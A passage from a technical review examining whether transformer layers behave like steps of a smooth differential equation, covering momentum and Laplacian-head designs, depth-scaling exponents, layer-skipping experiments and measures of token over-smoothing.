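In optimisation theory, looking ahead gives Nesterov's method its faster guaranteed convergence on smooth convex problems. In these networks, looking ahead contributes at most 0.005 of gains between 0.028 and 0.070. Another variant subtracts the block outputs from the velocity instead of adding them and still reaches 1.080 on TinyStories. If the energy were fixed, the sign would determine whether the updates descend or ascend it, but training can reverse the sign of the weights. A simpler interpretation is that the velocity provides additional skip connections by carrying the outputs of earlier blocks forward. Zimin and colleagues call optimisation algorithms "design analogies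 rather than literal solvers".

The parameter counts are less closely matched than they appear, because the reported model sizes leave out the separate table of token embeddings used to initialise the velocity. This table adds 38.6 million parameters to a 12-layer model of 123.6 million and 51.5 million to a 24-layer model of 353.6 million. It takes little computation but gives the network a second learned representation of every token.

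A separate group reproduced the effect in the October 2026 version of *SympFormer*, using a much smaller model (four layers of width 64) and five random seeds. Momentum with look-ahead lowered the mean loss from 2.659 to 2.575 on TinyStories and from 5.395 to 5.267 on OpenWebText. However, the momentum model had 6.7 million parameters and the ordinary one had 3.4 million. A second embedding table for the usual GPT-2 vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would account for nearly all of the extra parameters, so the replication has the same main confound as the original.

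SympFormer introduces a momentum rule for the token density in the reweighted geometry that makes softmax attention a gradient flow. In this geometry, the measure of a token's movement depends on where the other tokens are, so the velocity needs a correction as they move. The best version with the correction had a lower loss than the same momentum model without it, by 0.006 on TinyStories and 0.003 on OpenWebText, but took about 60% more GPU time. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.04. Using the same seeds for both models makes small differences easier to detect, but the correction, which is the part of the design specific to the density equation, still improves the loss very little.

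The March 2026 version of *SympFormer* had reported much larger gains from single runs of an eight-layer model on TinyStories. It compared five discretisations of the same accelerated equation. Their best losses ranged from 1.84 to 2.65, compared with 2.45 for the ordinary transformer. Both the lowest and highest losses came from the same second-order solver, applied to two mathematically equivalent forms of the equation. Accurate solutions of the two forms would have agreed, so the best network's advantage did not come from solving the equation accurately. All five networks took at least twice as long to train as the ordinary transformer.

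*Attention as Intrinsic Optimizers* (2025) compares models with a Nesterov-style change inside the attention block to ordinary models at equal computation. The change lowered the validation loss by 0.0136 in a model with 160 million parameters and by 0.0172 in one with 300 million. The modified models needed about 14% less computation to match the ordinary models' loss. This is better evidence of a practical gain, but still not evidence that ordinary attention minimises an energy.

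Momentum can also make the depth limit fail. The October version of SympFormer analyses linear attention, which uses the raw scores without a softmax, and leaves out normalisation and feed-forward blocks. Under certain conditions on the matrices, including that the value matrix has a positive eigenvalue, the lengths of the token vectors in the continuous model become infinite at a finite time. Adding layers and shortening the steps brings the network closer to the ODE if the network's total time is shorter than this, but makes the largest token length grow without bound if the total time is longer.

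### Laplacian heads

Deriving the heat equation required subtracting the leading term from the attention output. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, built this subtraction into the layer. Some heads use I − P in place of the attention matrix P, where I is the identity matrix. Apart from normalisation, such a head adds

W(xᵢ − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ)

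to token i, where W combines the head's value and output matrices. If W is −½ times the identity, the token moves halfway to its attention average, like the six tokens on a line in the earlier example. This is forward diffusion of the values over a graph whose edges carry the attention weights. If W is positive, the token moves away from the average and differences grow. Training sets W, so the design makes smoothing easy without forcing it.

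Laplacian heads add no parameters, and each requires only one extra subtraction per token. The table shows mean results over three seeds. The first two rows are for a vision transformer with 12 heads per layer, and the last two are for a smaller one with six heads per layer, trained on unlabelled images.

| Task | No Laplacian heads | Three per layer | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 81.45% | 82.73% | 82.32% |
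| CIFAR-100 accuracy | 75.12% | 75.81% | 77.04% |
| ImageNet accuracy, learned without labels | 72.08% | 73.34% | 72.94% |
| Image segmentation score | 30.27 | 32.11 | 30.04 |

Zhang and Papyan also trained language models with 135 million, 477 million and 1.45 billion parameters, using three or four seeds per setting. Making every head Laplacian lowered the validation loss in bits per byte by 0.4%, 0.7% and 0.9%. The relative gain grows with model size over this range, and the largest model is larger than any in the momentum or Runge–Kutta experiments.

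The better image classifiers had more similar tokens within each image. In the ImageNet models, adding Laplacian heads made the average cosine similarity between tokens of the same image rise more steeply with depth. It also reduced the share of total variance that came from differences within an image and increased the share that came from differences between classes.

This counts against treating all smoothing as a defect, because averaging can remove noise as well as information. Suppose tokens of one class have the value 1 and tokens of another −1, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The average of nine tokens from the first class still has mean 1, but the standard deviation of its noise falls to 1/3. If three of the nine come from the other class, the mean also falls to 1/3, so the average is no more informative than a single token. Smoothing helps when attention mostly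 connects tokens that should lead to the same answer.

In image classification, all the patches share one label, so a model can still classify an image when its tokens are nearly identical. Tokens in a text usually have to predict different next words, which they could not do if they all became identical. Zhang and Papyan found a more selective change in their language models. Tokens with the same next word varied less, relative to the differences between groups with different next words, and each sequence needed fewer directions to capture 99% of its variance. These results do not show that text tokens become nearly identical, because tokens confined to a few directions can still lie far apart, and Zhang and Papyan report cosines only for the image models.

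It is less clear whether smoothing causes the gains. In the ImageNet classifiers, smoothing increased with the number of Laplacian heads, but accuracy peaked at three in the setting shown above. The segmentation score fell back to about its original level when all heads were Laplacian. The identity matrix in I − P also gives each token a direct linear update, Wxᵢ, which an ordinary head provides only if the token attends to itself. Zhang and Papyan did not train a control with this term but without the subtracted average.

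### What a better score can show

If an equation-inspired design improves results, the equation suggested a useful change, but standard transformers do not necessarily follow that equation. The improvement may even be evidence that they do not. For example, Sinkhorn's algorithm can help only if ordinary attention is not already balanced. Similarly, subtracting the leading term by design should bring little benefit if ordinary heads already remove it effectively.

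The comparisons also differ in how well they isolate the change.

| Design | Extra parameters | Extra cost | Runs per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinkhorn attention | None | 2–8% more training time in three tasks | 4–6 |
| Runge–Kutta blocks | None | Two or four evaluations per encoder layer | One score reported |
| Momentum, original test | 15–31% | No extra block evaluations | One score reported |
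| Momentum, small replication | 94% | 23–41% more GPU time | 5 |
| Laplacian heads | None | One subtraction per token and head | 3–4 |

The experiments on Laplacian heads have the cleanest comparison and the largest models, but even the largest, at 1.45 billion parameters, is small for a language model in 2026. Gains at this size may not persist in larger models that train for longer.

A decisive experiment would vary only the property that the equation needs. For the ODE view, researchers could train networks of several depths with the same total time, then replace the Euler steps with a more accurate solver without retraining. Networks that follow an ODE should produce nearly the same outputs, with the difference shrinking as the number of layers grows, while networks that depend on their particular discrete steps should perform worse. Retraining after the switch would hide this contrast,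 because the weights would adapt to the new solver.

Testing the heat-equation explanation would require varying the normalisation, the value matrix and the inverse temperature independently. If diffusion of the density explains the benefit of Sinkhorn attention, the benefit should be greatest when V = −QᵀK and attention is narrow but still covers many tokens. If balanced attention is enough to produce the benefit, it should remain when V is unconstrained or has the opposite sign.

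Laplacian heads need to be compared with a version that learns separate multiples of I and P, and with a control that adds only the identity term. The momentum experiments lack a control, which could be either an ordinary transformer with a second embedding table or a momentum model whose velocity starts at zero. All of these tests need to use several seeds, equal computation and more than one model size.

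## Whether trained models follow smooth paths across layers

A token's hidden state is its vector after a given layer, and its successive hidden states form its path through the network. Researchers can record these paths in any open model without retraining it and check whether they look like Euler steps along a smooth curve.

### What smooth flow and averaging predict

If models with different numbers of layers L all follow the same ODE over the same total time, each layer should change a token by an amount proportional to 1/L. Neighbouring updates should also point in nearly the same direction, because the velocity has little time to change between them. If the velocity turns by 90° over the stack, neighbouring updates differ by about 4° with 24 layers and 2° with 48.

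Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues compare this account with two others in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026). In the first, each layer builds new abstractions from the previous layer's, so easy tokens should stop changing early, and a deeper model should add new stages without shrinking the existing updates. In the second, the layers act as an ensemble. Each layer supplies 1/L of the required change with its own error, and the errors partly cancel, as they do when one quantity is measured repeatedly. Updates again shrink as 1/L, but neighbouring updates need not align closely.

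The loss also falls with depth at different rates under smooth flow and averaging. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error in the final hidden state, which gives the following rates.

| Source of error | Error per layer | Total error | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler steps, errors in one direction | 1/L² | 1/L | 1/L² |
| Euler steps, independent errors | 1/L² | 1/L^(3/2) | 1/L³ |
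| Averaging, independent errors | 1/L | 1/√L | 1/L |

### Angles between hidden states

Liu and colleagues measured how far each layer turns the hidden state in Pythia, a family of open language models, using about two million tokens of web text. In the 24-layer Pythia-410M, the first and last layers turn the hidden state by nearly 90°, while most middle layers each turn it by about 26° (0.45 radians). This pattern fits 99.6% of tokens. The other 0.4% hardly turn in the later middle layers, and the ones the researchers inspected were the first tokens of documents.

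The angle, averaged over tokens and middle layers, falls roughly as 1/L from the shallowest Pythia model to the deepest. Qwen-2.5 and OPT models behave similarly. This counts against the idea that deeper models mainly add new stages, but it is consistent with both smooth flow and averaging.

The angles between neighbouring updates fit smooth flow less well. They are typically large, so the direction of one update is a weak predictor of the direction of the next. The step sizes also imply a winding path, because twenty-two steps of 0.45 radians add up to 9.9 radians, while two directions can be at most π radians apart.

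The updates can't be completely uncorrelated either if deeper models are to move tokens as far as shallower ones. They need at least a weak shared direction. In high dimension, 22 uncorrelated turns of 0.45 radians would leave a token about 84° from its starting direction, but 94 uncorrelated turns with the same total length would leave it only 54° away.

### The depth exponent

To measure how the loss depends on depth, Liu and colleagues used about 200 results reconstructed from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained at many sizes. They fitted

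loss = a/m^α + b/L^γ + c/D^δ + constant

where m is the width of the model and D is the number of training tokens. The depth exponent γ came out at 1.2 ± 0.3, close to the averaging prediction of 1. If the formula is right, this is six standard errors below 3 and nearly three below 2.

Width and depth are hard to separate in these data because the larger models are both wider and deeper. Liu and colleagues find that depth L grows roughly as width m^0.67, so a depth term of 1/L^1.2 behaves much like 1/m^0.8. The fitted width term, 1/m^0.98, is almost the same curve. The formula predicts held-out losses to within about 0.4%, but it could do so even if its split of the loss between width and depth were wrong.

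Refitting the formula to resampled data gave a depth exponent of 1.01 ± 0.02. This error is fifteen times smaller than the main fit's, possibly because the optimiser barely moves along directions that the data do not determine, so the main fit's wider error is safer to use.

### Teachers with smooth and random layers

To have a reference for interpreting the exponent, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on targets whose structure they knew. A random "teacher" network with 128 layers produced the targets, and "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to match its output probabilities. All were residual networks of width 32, made of normalised two-layer perceptrons. The teacher's layers either shared the same weights, which made its path smooth, or had independent weights, which made its path resemble a random walk.

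The exponent stayed close to 1 when the teacher's layers were independent, but depended on training when they were identical. With identical layers and fairly even teacher output probabilities, the exponent was near 1 early in training and rose to about 3 as training converged. When the teacher instead put most of the probability on a few outputs, training was much slower and the exponent was still near 1 after 40,000 steps.

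Liu and colleagues then gave the students a second-order update. The exponent rose to about 4 for the smooth teacher and stayed near 1 for the random one. A higher-order solver therefore helps only when the path across layers is smooth.

Like the language models, the students of the random teacher had updates that were even across layers, shrank as 1/L and were nearly perpendicular to those of neighbouring layers. From this resemblance and the exponent, Liu and colleagues concluded that most layers of a language model probably reduce error by averaging.

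Two of Liu and colleagues' results weaken this conclusion. First, the students of the smooth teacher also had large angles between neighbouring updates, although smaller than those of the other students, so large angles are poor evidence against a smooth target. Second, an exponent near 1 can also come from incomplete training on a smooth target, especially when the output probabilities are concentrated, as they often are in language. Liu and colleagues discount this explanation because they want to describe converged models. But developers usually stop training large language models while the loss is still falling, and the separate data term in the fit removes this effect only if it does not interact with depth.

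The toy networks also have no attention. Liu and colleagues argue that attention turns the ODE into a PDE without changing how error depends on depth. However, the exponents of 1 and 3 hold only if errors from different layers are independent. Attention passes one token's error to others, which could make later errors depend on earlier ones. If the errors all pointed in one direction, the averaging exponent would fall from 1 to 0 and the smooth exponent from 3 to 2.

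### Averaging can still produce an ODE

Chizat's mean ODE describes networks whose layers differ at random. Most of the error comes from these differences and falls as 1/√L with depth L, which gives an excess loss of order 1/L. Such a network would have small updates, weak alignment between neighbouring layers and a depth exponent near 1. A more accurate solver would hardly help, because the Euler error is already the smaller part of the total error.

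Liu and colleagues' results therefore count against the idea that every layer is an accurate Euler step, but they don't rule out a smooth flow that appears only after averaging over groups of neighbouring layers. In such a flow, nearby layers would share a velocity that changes gradually with depth, so updates should be less similar the further apart the layers are. If all middle layers instead estimate the same overall change, the updates of layers 5 and 6 should be no more alike than those of layers 5 and 20.

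In *Loop-μP*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity in a trained 48-layer language model. It was low overall but decreased with the distance between layers, as local averaging predicts. Models with 12 and 24 layers showed the same pattern. Before training, the updates of independent blocks of layers were nearly perpendicular.

Wang and colleagues also trained looped models, which run the same stack of layers several times. With eight passes, the total updates from any two passes had a positive cosine similarity, unless one of them was the last pass. Repeated Euler steps with an unchanging velocity field should produce this pattern. The looped models trained best when each update was divided by the number of passes, which is the ODE scaling. Ordinary layers do not share weights, so this success does not carry over to them.

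Liu and colleagues allow for a similar compromise, in which groups of layers perform different functions and averaging occurs within each group. They gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and disrupted the vectors for the landmark's name, so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored one hidden state at a time. Restoring a token of the name brought the answer back in an earlier group of layers, and restoring "downtown" did so in a later group. The order of the groups matters because the later one depends on what the earlier one retrieves. This evidence comes from one prompt, and the smaller Pythia models they tried did not answer it correctly.

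### Straighter paths and aligned Jacobians

A layer's Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes how its update responds to a small change in its input. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compared Jacobians across the layers of more than 30 language models. The directions in which the layers respond most strongly were similar from layer to layer. This alignment emerged during training and was strongest between neighbouring layers. Models with more alignment also did better on benchmarks.

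Similar Jacobians across layers are some of the best evidence that trained models follow smooth paths, because an ODE limit needs layers that change gradually. But similar Jacobians do not imply similar updates. Two layers that compute Jx + b₁ and Jx + b₂ have the same Jacobian, yet their updates point in very different directions if b₁ and b₂ are large and perpendicular.

Aubry and colleagues also found that training makes paths straighter. To compute their line-shape score, they rescale every step to length one and divide the number of steps by the distance between the path's two ends. A straight path scores 1, and a path of L mutually perpendicular steps scores √L. The average was 6.54 for untrained models and 4.25 for trained ones.

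These scores are compatible with the weakly aligned updates in Pythia. A path of 43 perpendicular steps would have the untrained score. Raising the average cosine between two steps from zero to just 0.03, an angle of about 88°, would lower it to the trained score. This small change increases the distance between the endpoints from 6.6 to 10.1 step lengths because it applies to 903 pairs of steps. If the average cosine stayed the same in deeper models, it would keep the total movement from vanishing.

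Modifying the training procedure can also increase alignment. *Gradient Smoothing* (2026) blended the weight updates of neighbouring layers while training an image transformer. As smoothing increased, successive layers' updates to the classification token became more alike and the token's path became straighter.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) studied sixteen language models with up to 27 billion parameters and concluded that their updates are correlated. This can be consistent with the large angles in Pythia because the two studies measure different things. Gahtan and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each text passage, then used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same passages are similar to one another at two layers. If one layer records a passage's topic along one axis and the next records it along a perpendicular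 axis, the updates are perpendicular but their CKA is 1.

Their effective depth ranges from 1, when all layers have equivalent states by this measure, to L, when the states are unrelated. Even perpendicular updates give a value below 2, because each hidden state contains the sum of all earlier updates. In fifteen of the sixteen models, the value was 20% to 44% lower than perpendicular updates would give. Versions of the same architectures with random weights fell in the same low range, so most of the similarity comes from the residual connections and is little evidence of whether training produces a smooth flow.

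### Fitting drift and noise to the paths

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted an equation of motion directly to recorded paths. They passed thousands of 50-token chunks of Thoreau's *Walden* through the 24-layer GPT-2 medium and followed the last token of each chunk. They modelled the motion as a rotation and stretching of the whole cloud of points, plus Gaussian noise. Interpolating between layers gave them a stochastic differential equation, and the clouds they simulated with it closely resembled the real ones from layer 12 to layer 16. The model of motion did not fit an untrained GPT-2.

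GPT-2's layers contain no randomness, so the noise represents whatever the token's current position does not predict, such as the influence of its context. The fitted variance of the noise depends only on the layer being predicted, so a forecast from layer 15 to layer 16 is about as inaccurate as one from layer 4 to layer 16, whereas on a continuous path the shorter forecast should be much better. In the interpolated equation, the variance of a one-layer forecast is only about a sixth of its value in the original fit. Part of the one-layer error may come from the linear map, which Sarfati and colleagues built by matching the main axes of the two clouds instead of choosing the map that predicts best.

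*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (Quemy, 2026) fitted the map by regression in two small Pythia models. To reduce the effect of context, Quemy averaged the hidden states at all positions followed by the same token, which gave 25,268 average paths for Pythia-160M. A linear map plus a constant explained 57% to 91% of the variance of their steps, depending on the layer, and nonlinear terms added little. For individual hidden states, the nonlinear share of the step was larger, with a median of 17%.

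The remaining noise was correlated from layer to layer. When Quemy simulated paths with fresh noise at every step, the cloud of simulated tokens in the middle of the network was only about half as wide as the real one. When each simulated token instead kept the residuals of one real token, the cloud had nearly the right width until the final step. Individual tokens therefore deviate persistently from the average flow, which a pure random walk would not reproduce.

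Quemy also tested whether the flow follows the gradient of log ρ, the drift behind the heat equation. A token's step has a positive inner product with this gradient if it moves towards denser regions and a negative one if it moves away. The product was positive for 48% of tokens, compared with 49% after shuffling the gradients among tokens. In simulated flows that did follow the gradient, the same test gave 100%.

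This is strong evidence that whole layers of these models do not move representations up or down that density gradient. It is weaker evidence about attention because the theory concerns the density of tokens in a single sequence, whereas Quemy pooled many texts. The steps also include the feed-forward blocks, which could hide a drift caused by attention.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2025, *Transformer Dynamics*) found that paths in the larger Llama 3.1 8B first curve and then straighten, with longer steps at each successive layer. When they displaced a hidden state, it quickly returned close to its original path. They observed this in a low-dimensional projection, so some of the displacement could have persisted in directions the projection left out. Returning to the path would make the forward pass robust, but a network of discrete steps can be robust in this way without approximating an ODE.

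### Removing and swapping layers

Removing a layer tests whether later layers depend on it. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, expand a residual network in a way that makes this dependence explicit. If layer i adds λFᵢ to its input, the output for an input z is

z + λ Σᵢ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σᵢ<ⱼ Fⱼ′(z) Fᵢ(z) + …

In the first sum, each layer acts on the original input, so the layers form an ensemble. The second sum contains the response of each layer j to what an earlier layer i has added, and further terms involve longer chains of layers. Dherin and Munn call the whole series a hierarchical ensemble, a sense of "ensemble" broad enough to include an exact Euler solver.

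For dx/dt = −x with 24 Euler steps, the series begins 1 − 1 + 0.479 − 0.146 and sums to 0.360. The first two terms, which form the simple ensemble, sum to zero. Smooth flow therefore depends on the later terms, in which layers respond to one another. Skipping a layer is one way to measure these terms.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten grade-school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed the updates of later layers. Skipping a layer in the second half changed those updates much less and had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, although it still affected the prediction for the current token. The second half thus resembles the simple ensemble more than the first half does.

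Through much of the first half of the stack, updates tend to point against the running sum, removing part of it. Around the middle, they abruptly begin to reinforce it, and their relative size drops. An ODE's velocity can change with depth, but such a sudden change is hard to reconcile with a velocity that varies slowly throughout the stack.

Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps from the hidden states of a shallower Qwen model to those of a deeper one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as expected if both models follow the same flow with different step sizes. Averaging would also produce this result, because a token halfway through either model would have received about half of its total change.

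Other experiments confirm that most single layers are dispensable. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Furman and colleagues found that deleting any layer except the first barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted layers and swapped adjacent ones in several language models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and those with more layers were more robust.

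Both smooth flow and averaging predict this robustness, since each of the L layers makes only about 1/L of the total change. Swapping neighbouring layers in models of several depths would distinguish them better. If the two layers are independent, with updates of size 1/L, swapping them changes the result by about 1/L². If the layers are samples of one smooth velocity field, neighbours are nearly identical and the change falls to about 1/L³. Going from 24 layers to 48 would therefore reduce the effect of a swap to a quarter if the layers are independent, and to an eighth if they sample a smooth field.

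Models may rely more on the order of their layers when solving harder problems. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that in Pythia models, updates were less similar to the running sum when a question required more reasoning steps. This suggests that the layers added more new information instead of refining existing information. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that the models they studied used more of their depth on harder problems. The disagreement may come from the different models or measures, but averaging alone does not explain why updates would change with the number of reasoning steps.

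### The first and last layers

The first layer receives a vector for each token that does not yet reflect the surrounding text. Lad and colleagues describe the first stage of processing as adding local context to these vectors. In the Pythia models, the first layer also changes the length of the hidden state considerably. If its update is perpendicular to the input and three times as long, the hidden state turns by 72°, and later layers start from a longer vector, which is harder to turn.

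The same effect may explain why the vectors for the first tokens of documents stop changing direction early. Gahtan and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 8B the vector at the first position becomes about 310 times as long as usual by the second layer. Ordinary updates would hardly change the direction of such a long vector.

The last layer prepares the hidden state for the output step, where the model compares it with a vector for every entry in its vocabulary. Lad and colleagues propose that this layer sharpens the prediction by removing features that are no longer needed. Part of the large final angle in Pythia may also come from the software library that Liu and colleagues used, which returns the last hidden state after the model's final normalisation. This normalisation rescales each axis by a learned amount, which can change the vector's direction.

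The large first and last angles stay about the same in deeper Pythia models. In the limit of infinite depth they would be sudden jumps, so an ODE could describe at most the layers between them. When Liu and colleagues counted only those layers in the loss fit, the depth exponent changed from 1.2 ± 0.3 to 1.1 ± 0.2. Excluding one layer at each end may not suit every model. In Llama 3.1 70B the relative size of the updates rises again over the last few layers, and Liu and colleagues suspect that several final layers of the OPT models also perform a fixed operation.

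## Whether tokens become alike in trained models

Researchers test for over-smoothing by comparing all the tokens of a sequence after each layer, because the path of a single token does not show whether it is approaching the others. Their result depends partly on how they measure similarity.

### Four measures of similarity

Mean cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two tokens, averaged over all pairs. It does not depend on vector length, so it equals 1 whenever all tokens point the same way. The distance from the token mean is the combined size of the differences between each token and the average token, which is similar to the spread in Dong and colleagues' theorem.

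Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, also use the ratio of this distance to the size of the part removed. They call it the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency content, because the average of a signal is its zero-frequency part. All other frequencies count as high, so the order of the tokens does not affect the ratio.

Effective rank estimates how many directions the tokens occupy. The singular values of the table of token vectors measure how far the tokens extend along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing them by their sum gives shares pₖ, and the effective rank is

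exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

This equals r if r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. The table compares three of the measures for 100 tokens.

| Arrangement | Mean cosine | High/low ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, length 1 | 0 | 9.9 | 100 |
| The same, plus a shared perpendicular vector of length 3 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 58 |
| Ten perpendicular clusters of ten identical tokens | 0.09 | 3 | 10 |
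| Two opposite clusters of equal size | −0.01 | Infinite | 1 |
| Perpendicular, one token 310 times as long | 0 | 9.9 | 5 |

The shared vector in the second row makes the tokens nearly parallel but leaves the distance between any two of them the same as in the first row. A later layer could subtract the shared vector and recover the differences. The effective rank stays high because the 99 small singular values add up to more than the single large one. Another version of the measure computes each share from the squared singular values, which lowers the effective rank from 58 to 2.2.

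The ten tight clusters barely affect the mean cosine, so the mean could miss the metastable states that the theory predicts. A histogram of the cosines of all pairs would show the clusters as a spike at 1 containing 9% of the pairs.

Measurements can disagree in the same way. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a Mamba2 model, which uses recurrence instead of attention. From layer 19 to the output, the effective rank fell from 42% to 17% of its maximum, while the mean cosine hardly changed, going from 0.95 to 0.91.

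Absolute distance has a different weakness, which is that it can vanish without the tokens aligning in direction. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) infers that the mean cosine approaches 1 because the distance to the set of states with identical tokens vanishes. This inference holds only if token lengths stay above some minimum. Perpendicular tokens that all shrink towards zero also come arbitrarily close to one another, but their cosine remains 0.

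### Language models whose tokens align

ALBERT, which reuses one set of weights in every layer, provides the closest match to the clustering theorems. Geshkovski and colleagues passed a randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph through ALBERT XLarge v2 and plotted the inner products between all pairs of tokens. A spike near 1 kept growing through the 24th and last layer, and grew further when they extended the network to 48 layers.

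ALBERT also resembles the simplified equations in using Post-LN, having no causal mask, and keeping its tokens almost exactly on a sphere. The tokens stay near a sphere because the learned rescaling factors in its normalisation are nearly equal, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008. Most current language models have a causal mask, Pre-LN and different weights in each layer, so results from one paragraph of text run through ALBERT are weak evidence about them.

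Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained GPT-2 Medium on WikiText-103. In every layer they plotted, the most common cosine between two tokens was 1. They describe this as a partial collapse, in which many tokens share a direction but others do not. If half the tokens were aligned, about a quarter of all pairs would have a cosine of 1. The peak at 1 was already present in layer 12 of 24, so the plots show that tokens align but don't show that alignment increases gradually with depth.

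Tokens seem to align less in larger models. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between pairs of tokens in 100 text passages. In the smallest GPT-2, almost all pairs ended up near 1, and Qwen3-0.6B moved in the same direction but less far. In GPT2-xl and Qwen3-32B, similarity stayed moderate or fell after an early rise. Tokens aligned less in GPT2-xl even though it has 48 layers and the smallest GPT-2 has 12, which is hard to explain if extra layers simply give the same clustering process more time.

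To compare models, Liu and colleagues mostly use the rank correlation between layer number and mean similarity. This statistic measures how consistently similarity rises, not how much. A steady rise from 0.1 to 0.12 scores as high as one from 0.1 to 0.9. When they instead averaged similarity over the last few layers, they found a weaker version of the same trend with model size.

Results for newer models conflict. *ShiftRAG* (2026) reports that tokens become more aligned and their effective rank falls in Gemma2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, most clearly in the late layers. Hoang and colleagues found much less collapse in six transformers, which on average kept 87% of their highest effective rank at the output. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept 89.5%, while Qwen2.5-32B, the largest, kept 63.2%. The average also varied across the seven datasets, from a low of 62% on lists of random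 keys and values to a high of 94%.

How token length is treated could explain part of the disagreement over Llama. In the table of arrangements above, a single vector as long as the one at Llama's first position reduces the effective rank from 100 to 5. Hoang and colleagues measure the output after the final normalisation, which makes token lengths similar again. Measuring just before that step could give a much lower rank even if the other tokens were equally diverse.

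### Attention collapse in VGGT

VGGT is a transformer that reconstructs camera positions and 3D geometry from a set of images. When the input has more than a few hundred frames, all tokens in its deep layers attend to nearly the same areas. *Analyzing the Mechanism of Attention Collapse in VGGT from a Dynamics Perspective* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a diffusion model in which the token density collapses to a point.

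Their derivation starts from attention that is almost uniform, the opposite of the narrow window that leads to a heat equation. Its mean-field limit is

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ∇(δF/δρ)),  F = (α/2) ∬ ⟨x,y⟩ ρ(x) ρ(y) dx dy

with α > 0. This contains no Laplacian. If m is the mean token, the velocity is −α times the part of m that lies along the sphere, so tokens move away from their mean. Collapse requires the opposite sign. Li and colleagues then state that entropy falls at the rate ∫ρ|∇log ρ|², which is the law for the backward heat equation and does not follow from their equation with either sign. They also omit the residual connection, without which attention tends to collapse even when no diffusion is involved.

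Li and colleagues varied the strength of token merging, which speeds up VGGT by replacing each group of similar tokens with a single token. They computed the entropy of the attention matrix's singular values at five merging strengths.

| Merging strength | Measured entropy | Theoretical entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.724 | 0.741 |
| 0.3 | 0.790 | 0.778 |
| 0.5 | 0.827 | 0.814 |
| 0.7 | 0.855 | 0.850 |
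| 0.9 | 0.873 | 0.887 |

The theoretical values match, to within rounding, the least-squares straight line through the measured ones. Only the straightness of the line comes from the model, since its height and slope come from the data. The measured values, however, flatten out, rising by 0.066 in the first step and 0.019 in the last. Li and colleagues also report a good fit for the effective rank, but their rank is 500 raised to the power of the entropy, so this fit is not independent evidence.

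Merging could raise the entropy without any diffusion, because similar tokens produce similar rows in the attention matrix and merging removes the duplicates. The model also implies that longer inputs should collapse more slowly, because its bound on the rank falls like exp(−αℓ/N) after ℓ layers with N tokens, but VGGT collapses when inputs are long. The heatmaps are therefore evidence that attention becomes uniform in this network, but the fit adds little support for a diffusion equation.

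### Growth factors for patterns across tokens

Dovonon and colleagues measured pretrained models and found that over-smoothing is not inevitable. In four image transformers trained on ImageNet, the token representations became smoother with depth, although their effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In ViT-Ti, a small image transformer trained on CIFAR-100, they became less smooth by every measure. Crammed BERT, a language model, alternated between more and less smoothing.

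To explain the difference, they analyse a network that repeats one layer with a fixed attention matrix A. Let H be the product of the value and output projection matrices. Suppose that A multiplies some pattern across the tokens by λ, and that H multiplies some direction in token space by v. A component with this pattern and direction then grows in each layer by the factor

1 + vλ

The 1 comes from the residual connection. Each row of A sums to one, so the uniform pattern, in which all tokens are equal, has λ = 1. All other patterns have |λ| < 1 if every attention weight is positive. If two tokens each give weight 0.6 to themselves and 0.4 to the other, the difference between them has λ = 0.2. The table shows how much each pattern grows over 24 layers.

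| Layer | Uniform pattern, λ = 1 | Difference, λ = 0.2 | Difference relative to uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0.5 | 17,000 | 9.8 | 0.0006 |
| v = −0.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.08 | 1.3 million |
| v = 0.5, no residual connection | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

For v = 0.5, the tokens move almost ten times further apart but become nearly parallel, because their shared part grows far more. For v = −0.5, they move closer together in absolute terms while their relative differences grow. Without the residual connection, the factor becomes vλ, and the uniform pattern dominates whatever the sign of v.

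The tokens collapse again when v is strongly negative. At v = −3, each layer multiplies the uniform pattern by −2 and the difference by 0.4, so the tokens become alike while flipping sign in every layer. In this example, the difference grows relative to the uniform pattern only for v between −1.67 and 0.

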